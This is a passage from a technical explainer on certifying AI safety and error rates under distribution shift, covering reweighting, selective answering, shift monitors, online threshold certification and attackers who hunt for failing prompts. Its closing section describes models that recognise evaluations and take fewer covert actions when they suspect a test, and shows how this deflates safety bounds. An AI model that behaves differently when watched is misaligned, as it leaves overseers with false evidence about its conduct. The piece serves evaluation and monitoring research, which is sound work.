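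The evidence for the corrected methods is weaker. The corrected Hoeffding version never returned a model, so it could not fail. For the t version, even 25 independent trials without a failure would give an exact upper bound of 11.3 percent on the failure rate, above the 5 percent limit.

Giguere attributes the need for more data to the weights, which increase both the range and the variance of the scores. Another cause is that useful models are closer to the limit when they have to be fair for every allowed mix. For the definition called predictive equality, the most accurate model found under the original mix was inside the limit by 0.0126, while the most accurate one that stayed fair after the shift was inside by only 0.0021. Approving the second model requires a margin of error one-sixth as large, which takes about 36 times as much data even before allowing for the weights.

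The correction is also more cautious than necessary when a fairness claim compares two averages. The method finds the worst mix of users separately for each average, so it may combine one mix that is bad for women with another that is bad for men, although only one mix can occur.

The correction also reduced accuracy. In most of the experiments, the best accuracy found for models that stayed fair after the shift was about five percentage points lower than for models that were fair only on the original mix, and the corrected algorithms were even less accurate.

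The 2022 paper made the stronger claim that its version of the method, Shifty, loses no accuracy if it has enough data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran its experiments with the original code and the same two datasets, Brazil and Adult. They found support for the fairness guarantee but could not confirm the claim about accuracy. They also point out that Shifty and the competing methods used different classifiers and optimizers, which makes their accuracy hard to compare.

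### When the stated limit is wrong

A correction is only as reliable as the limit the tester sets. The table shows the example's results when the tester correctly expects 30 percent of requests to be difficult and when the tester expects only 20 percent. The true average harm is 5.2 percent in both cases, and the figures leave out sampling error.

| Correction | What the tester has to know about deployment | Result if the tester expects 30% | Result if the tester expects 20% |
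|---|---|---|---|
| Add the total variation distance | The largest change in the probability of any event | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | A limit on the divergence | 14.8% | 8.2% |
| Multiply by the largest weight | How many times more common any kind of request can become | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Reweight by group | Every group's share, and that nothing changes within groups | 5.2% | 3.8% |

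With the wrong expectation, the two tightest corrections fall below the true average. Even with a sampling margin added, the reweighted t bound from 10,000 prompts is typically 4.2 percent and almost always too low. The reweighted average falls by 0.14 points for every percentage point by which the tester underestimates the share of difficult requests.

The two looser corrections still cover the true average here because difficult requests produce harm only 15 percent of the time. If difficult requests always produced harm, the change in mix would raise average harm by the full 20 points, and a tester who allowed for only 10 would report too low a figure.

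Developers can check group shares after release without judging any outputs for harm, if they can tell which group each request belongs to. If 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen requests are difficult, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the share of difficult requests is 32.5 percent. A developer who uses this bound as the upper limit has to reserve part of δ for the chance that it is too low.

Checking the group shares doesn't reveal changes within a group. Suppose half of the difficult test prompts have a harm rate of 5 percent and the other half a rate of 25 percent, for an average of 15 percent. If the more harmful half makes up 80 percent of difficult requests in deployment, the average harm rate for difficult requests rises to 21 percent and the overall average to 7.0 percent. Reweighting with the correct group shares would still give 5.2 percent. Splitting the difficult requests into two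 groups would fix this error, but each group would then have fewer test prompts, and a small group may need a large weight.

Reweighting also can't estimate the harm for a group that was missing from the test. The tester can count all of that group's outputs as the worst possible. If a new kind of request makes up 5 percent of deployment and the other 95 percent have the 70/30 mix, the average harm is at most

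0.95 × 5.2% + 5% = 9.9%.

This still requires a limit on the new group's share, which is hard to justify when nobody knows what form the change will take.

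## Requests after release that differ from the test set

Developers often release a system without any limit on how far users' requests may differ from the test requests. HC-RLHF, for example, assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to a certificate when this assumption fails.

### A classifier that may decline to answer

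The main experiments use classifiers that identify what a user wants from a virtual assistant, such as an account balance or a restaurant booking. A second, simpler model scores each prediction's reliability. If the score reaches a threshold, the system answers. Otherwise, it declines so that a person can take over.

Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. The target mean is then the error rate among answered requests, and the certificate is meant to keep it at or below 10 percent. Priye and colleagues state the same goal as a precision of at least 0.90, where precision is the share of answers that are right. The certificate works as follows:

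1. Use planning data to fix the reliability score, a starting threshold and a list of lower thresholds.
2. Draw a fresh, labeled certification sample. Count the requests answered at the starting threshold and the wrong answers among them.
3. Compute the exact pass-or-fail upper bound on the error rate. If it is at most 10 percent, the threshold passes, and the next lower one gets the same test.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, decline every request.

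This is the fixed-order testing described earlier for candidate models, so each test can use the full δ. If several groups of requests each need their own certificate, δ is split equally among them.

With δ = 0.05 and a true error rate of 5 percent, 179 answered requests give an 80 percent chance of passing. Fifty groups would need 450 answered requests each, or 13,407 each if the true error rate were 9 percent.

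Priye and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of all requests that the system answers. "Answer rate" is a safer name, because this share is unrelated to the coverage of a confidence bound.

The experiments on changing requests use CLINC150, a public dataset that includes out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the assistant's categories. Out-of-scope requests make up 6.25 percent of the pool that supplied the certification samples but 18.18 percent of the dataset's official test mix. The dataset alone can therefore simulate certifying an assistant on one mix of requests and deploying it on another.

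In a made-up example, the system answers 90 percent of in-scope requests and gets 3 percent of those answers wrong. It also answers 60 percent of out-of-scope requests, always wrongly. If 6.25 percent of requests are out of scope, its precision is 0.929, which meets the target. Precision falls to 0.845 when 18.18 percent of requests are out of scope, and to 0.754 when 30 percent are.

In the real experiment, precision was 0.753 when 30 percent of requests were out of scope. This means nearly one answer in four was wrong, while the certified limit was one in ten.

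### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift can change how often each request occurs, how often each class of answer is correct, or which answer is correct for a given request.

| What changes | What stays the same | Detection without new labels | Repair without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, P(x) (covariate shift) | The correct answer to each request, P(y given x) | Compare old and new requests | Weight old requests by how much more common they have become |
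| Class shares, P(y) (label shift) | The requests within each class, P(x given y) | Compare how often the system predicts each class | Estimate the new shares from the predictions and weight each class |
| Outcomes given inputs, P(y given x) (concept shift) | The mix of requests, P(x) | Impossible from the requests alone | Impossible |

Both repairs work only if the old data contain every kind of request that users now send.

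The repair for class shares uses the same formula as the correction for a judge with known error rates. Suppose a classifier flags 70 percent of out-of-scope requests and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If it flags 24.5 percent of new requests, the estimated out-of-scope share is

(0.245 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 30%.

This estimate fails if the requests within a class have changed too. New slang could make the classifier flag more in-scope requests as out of scope, which would look like a rise in out-of-scope requests. Unlabeled data can show that something changed, but often not which kind of shift caused it.

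For harm scores, y is the harm of the system's output. Even if users send exactly the same prompts as before, the harm from a given input can change because the developer updates the model, or because a website that an agent relies on starts to return different content.

### Where reweighting works and where it cannot

The out-of-scope requests in the CLINC150 experiment are an example of changed class shares. When Priye and colleagues resampled the certification data using the true new shares, precision recovered from 0.753 to 0.935, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests.

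Resampling also discards data. A tester who wants to raise the share of out-of-scope requests in a sample from 6.25 to 30 percent can keep all of those requests but only about 16 percent of the others. That leaves about a fifth of the original sample for the certificate.

A developer would usually have to estimate the new shares. When a classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones estimated the weights, the system answered more requests, at a rate of 0.687, but its precision was 0.867, below the target of 0.90.

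Estimated weights can also fail without visible signs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) estimated them from the internal representations of four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. These representations have so many dimensions that, for three of the four classifiers, a simple model could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. The model therefore rated every old prompt as extremely unlikely under the new distribution, and every weight fell to the minimum the method allowed. Because the weights were all equal, they had no effect. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions helped on one kind of shift, but Leong didn't test it on the others.

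Better weight estimates cannot correct for a change in outcomes. Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning some of the system's confident, correct answers into errors while keeping the requests the same. Each request was as common as before, so its correct weight was 1, and reweighting would have returned the old certificate.

When the change affected 5 percent of the eligible answers, recertifying with new labels brought precision back to 0.913 but lowered the answer rate to 0.517. At 10 percent, no threshold passed in any repetition. Raising the threshold normally removes the least reliable answers, but the errors here were in high-confidence answers.

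### How quickly monitors react

Leong's monitor can detect a shift in requests without labels. It compares the distribution of a safety classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with that of a fixed reference sample, and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a limit. In a benchmark of 800 runs, with four classifiers and five kinds of shift, it raised an alarm after the shift in 91.5 percent of runs. In 86.8 percent of runs, it did this and also raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the shift.

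The shifts in this benchmark were unusually easy to detect because the reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. The scores would have changed even if the classifier had stayed just as accurate. Leong points out that the benchmark tests whether a monitor can detect that scores have changed, not whether accuracy has fallen. Varied production traffic raised the false alarm rate to 5.4 times its previous level, unless the monitor was recalibrated on similar traffic.

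Different kinds of shift need different signals to detect them. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose an answer from a list of options, for instance to sort customer messages or news articles. Each test stream contained 200 familiar items followed by 200 from a shifted source. A monitor that measured how far inputs lay from the reference data detected 97 to 98 percent of the changes, within 6 to 12 items on average, when the new items came from an unfamiliar subject area or included requests that fitted none of the offered options.

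The same monitor detected at most 1 percent of changes in class shares. Each news article still looked familiar, and the model was just as confident about it. A test that counted the predicted classes in a window of 50 items detected 95 percent of these changes with the smaller model and 99 percent with the larger. Detection took about 36 items. On streams without a shift, the test gave false alarms 6 and 10 percent of the time, above the intended 5 percent.

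An alarm can go off even when the error rate hasn't risen. After the class shares changed, the smaller model was more accurate than on the familiar test data, partly because news articles were easier than the average task. The larger model's accuracy barely changed under the milder class imbalance but fell from 91.4 to 87.4 percent under the stronger one.

If the outcomes change but the requests don't, a monitor can detect the change only from labels. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labeled 5 percent of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. When 2.5 percent of outcomes changed, it detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3 percent of runs.

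Detecting a rise in the error rate from labeled answers is slow. By a standard sample-size calculation, a single test at the 5 percent significance level needs about 540 labels to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 percent. Splitting that significance level across two signals, each checked 40 times, raises the requirement to about 1,370 labels. If one in 20 answers is labeled, the system would give more than 27,000 answers before collecting that many labels, including nearly 700 more errors than at the old rate.

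### Certified thresholds on unfamiliar data

Saeed and colleagues also checked whether certified thresholds kept the error rate among answered items below 10 percent after a shift. They ran 27 tests on each of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using nine shifted datasets and three training runs. The exact bound certified each threshold at δ = 0.1, but the guarantee applied only to the kind of data used for certification.

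| Rule | Tests above the limit, smaller model | Tests above the limit, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's highest option probability, one threshold from familiar and practice data | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Learned risk score, one threshold from the same data | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Proposed system, which sends unfamiliar inputs to a stricter threshold | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| Same risk score as the proposed system, stricter threshold for every input | 3 of 27 | 2 of 27 |

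The practice data came from two other shifted datasets. The rule in the last row used whichever of two thresholds had the lower error tolerance, one certified on familiar data and the other on the practice data. Saeed and colleagues found this rule while analyzing their results, so it needs a new test. With the larger model, the rule answered 52.7 percent of shifted inputs, compared with 60.1 percent for the proposed system.

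Two or three failures in 27 tests are hard to interpret, because even with no shift, certification at δ = 0.1 could produce an average of up to 2.7 unsafe thresholds in 27 attempts. The tests were also not independent, since they reused test items and each training run used the same threshold rule on all nine datasets.

At a stricter limit of 5 percent, the proposed system had no failures, but only because it declined to answer every shifted input with the smaller model and 98.6 percent of them with the larger.

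Under some shifts, no confidence threshold keeps the error rate low. On two of the unfamiliar datasets, the smaller model was wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time even on the 5 percent of decisions where it was most confident. Another test removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. The proposed system still answered about 60 percent of these items, whichever model it used.

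Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm gave mixed results. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of streams above the 10 percent limit fell from 98 to 44 percent with the smaller model, but only from 100 to 84 percent with the larger. On a dataset with many out-of-scope requests, the share rose from 20 to 38 percent with the smaller model. That model answered fewer requests under the stricter threshold, but its answers were no safer.

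### Certifying thresholds while the system runs

An alternative is to keep testing thresholds after release. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method of this kind for organizations, such as hospitals, that run their own specialized language model. A fixed rule checks each output, for example for a dangerous dose, and the hospital wants at most a share α of its released outputs to fail this check.

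The method plays a version of the betting game for each of 15 thresholds. Whenever a threshold would release an output, the gambler's wealth for that threshold is multiplied by

1 − λ·(F − α),

where F is 1 if the output fails the check and 0 if it passes. With α = 0.10 and a stake of λ = 0.5, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55. Once the wealth is high enough, the threshold is certified, and the system uses the most permissive certified threshold.

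At δ = 0.05 and α = 0.10, certifying a threshold takes about 520 checked outputs, even if none of them fail. The method sets its stake from the average result so far, and in this case the stake is only about 0.12. An exact test with the same share of δ and a fixed sample size would need 61 outputs with no failures. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the betting on calibration data before release.

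The tests used 16 kinds of stream, made by putting medical and mathematical questions in unfavorable orders. Three methods that certify a threshold once, before release, broke the limit in 4, 4 and 7 of the 16 cases, while the online method never broke it.

However, the online method released nothing in 9 of the 16 cases, which conflicts with the paper's claim that it avoids both violations and total refusal in every case. The methods can be compared fairly only on cases where they released something. The online method broke the limit in none of its 7 such cases, while the fixed methods broke it in 4 of 7, 4 of 6 and 7 of 8. The streams only reordered existing questions, so they don't show how the method handles new kinds of request.

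The online method needs a verdict on every output, including those the system withholds. Without verdicts on withheld outputs, it can't determine whether a more permissive threshold would be safe. If the check is quick enough to run before release, the hospital doesn't need the method, because it can withhold every output that fails. The method helps when verdicts arrive later, but someone still has to check outputs that no patient or doctor will see.

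It also assumes that a safe threshold stays safe throughout a testing period. In the basic version, a certified threshold stays certified permanently, even if the model later gets worse. A second version cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule and starts again. Khosravi and Huo suggest doing this every 1,000 to 2,000 outputs, or every 200 to 500 if the model changes often. A sudden change just after certification could therefore go uncorrected for hundreds of outputs.

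*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a more general reason for needing verdicts on withheld outputs. Kotte argues that if the system gets feedback only on what it releases and the data can change in any way, no method that sometimes releases an output can guarantee that the error rate stays below a limit at all times. Khosravi and Huo say that their method stays valid with feedback only on released outputs, but that it can then no longer move to a more permissive threshold. The two claims are compatible because Khosravi and Huo assume that the sudden deterioration Kotte allows does not happen.

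Kotte tested 16 transfers in which a threshold calibrated on one dataset was used on another. With a limit of 10 percent, fixed thresholds failed on 14. Thresholds that adjusted after each error also failed on 14, at all seven adjustment speeds. Under gradual change over time, however, these adjustments cut failures from 15 of 25 to 1 of 25.

The transfers were difficult because the models' error rates on the new data were between 40 and 84 percent. Let μ be the error rate over all requests and p the share answered. The answered requests may contribute at most αp errors, and the declined ones at most 1 − p, so

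μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.10, any method must decline at least a third of requests if μ is 40 percent, and at least 82 percent if μ is 84 percent. A method could reach these minimums only if its score ranked errors perfectly.

A monitor that received a verdict on every output did not fail on any of the 16 transfers. Kotte reports that it released 65 to 97 percent of outputs, but those figures come from other streams, where the limit was easier to meet. The monitor may therefore have avoided failure on the difficult transfers largely by withholding outputs.

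### People who search for failing prompts

Some users change the distribution on purpose. They try prompts until one makes the system produce something harmful, then reuse that prompt or share it. Each new prompt depends on the system's earlier responses, so no fixed distribution describes these users' requests.

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary traffic and finds no harmful outputs. The exact 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.03 percent, so the true rate could still be one in 10,000. At that rate, if 100 people each try 100 ordinary prompts, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them gets a harmful output.

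Once that prompt circulates, its share of traffic can grow quickly. If the prompt works every time and makes up 1 percent of requests, the average harm is at least 1 percent, more than 30 times the bound. Adding the total variation distance to the bound would still give a valid bound, but only if the developer could guarantee a limit on the share of such requests.

A developer can instead test the system against attackers. If an automated attack gets 100 attempts per run and fails in all 300 independent runs, the exact upper bound on its success rate per run is about 1 percent. That bound applies only to this attack, with this number of attempts, on this version of the system, and not to attacks invented later. Even if the developer blocks the prompts that attackers find, the distribution of requests can still change, because attackers can look for other prompts.

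### Systems that recognize a test

A system may also behave differently in tests than in use if it can tell when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance but worse than people.

That experiment measured whether models can recognize a test, not whether recognizing it changes their behavior. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning showed awareness of a test than when it did not. The experiments indicated that this awareness was part of the cause.

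To see the effect on a bound, suppose a model produces harmful outputs 0.1 percent of the time when it treats a prompt as a test and 5 percent of the time otherwise. It recognizes 80 percent of test prompts and mistakes 10 percent of real prompts for tests. The average harm is then

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08% in the test, and
0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.51% in use.

With 10,000 test prompts, a typical exact upper bound is about 1.3 percent, less than a third of the average in use.

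A model can recognize a test only from something in its input, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually neat set of files. The problem is therefore a shift in inputs, because prompts that look real are rarer in the test than in use. In the example, they make up 20 percent of test prompts and 90 percent of prompts in use, so the largest weight is 90/20, or 4.5. Multiplying the bound by 4.5 gives 5.7 percent, which covers the true average if the harm rate depends only on whether the model suspects a test. If the model recognized 99 percent of test prompts, the weight would be 90, and if it recognized all of them, the test would provide no evidence about its behavior in use.

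This correction requires the tester to know how often the model suspects a test, and asking the model directly may not reveal this. It is more reliable to remove clues that the model is being tested. A developer can do this by running a new model on prompts that real users wrote, with the same system instructions as in normal use. This is harder for agents, because the tester usually has to simulate the tools and websites they use, and flaws in the simulation can reveal that it is a test.

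After release, the developer can score a random sample of real outputs. If the developer chooses the sample after the model has produced the outputs, the model can't behave differently on the sampled ones. In the example, 1,000 real outputs would contain about 45 harmful ones, compared with about 11 in 1,000 test outputs. Sampling also picks up prompts that attackers have found and changes in users' requests. But each bound covers only the period the sample came from, and users have already received the harmful outputs by the time the developer computes it.
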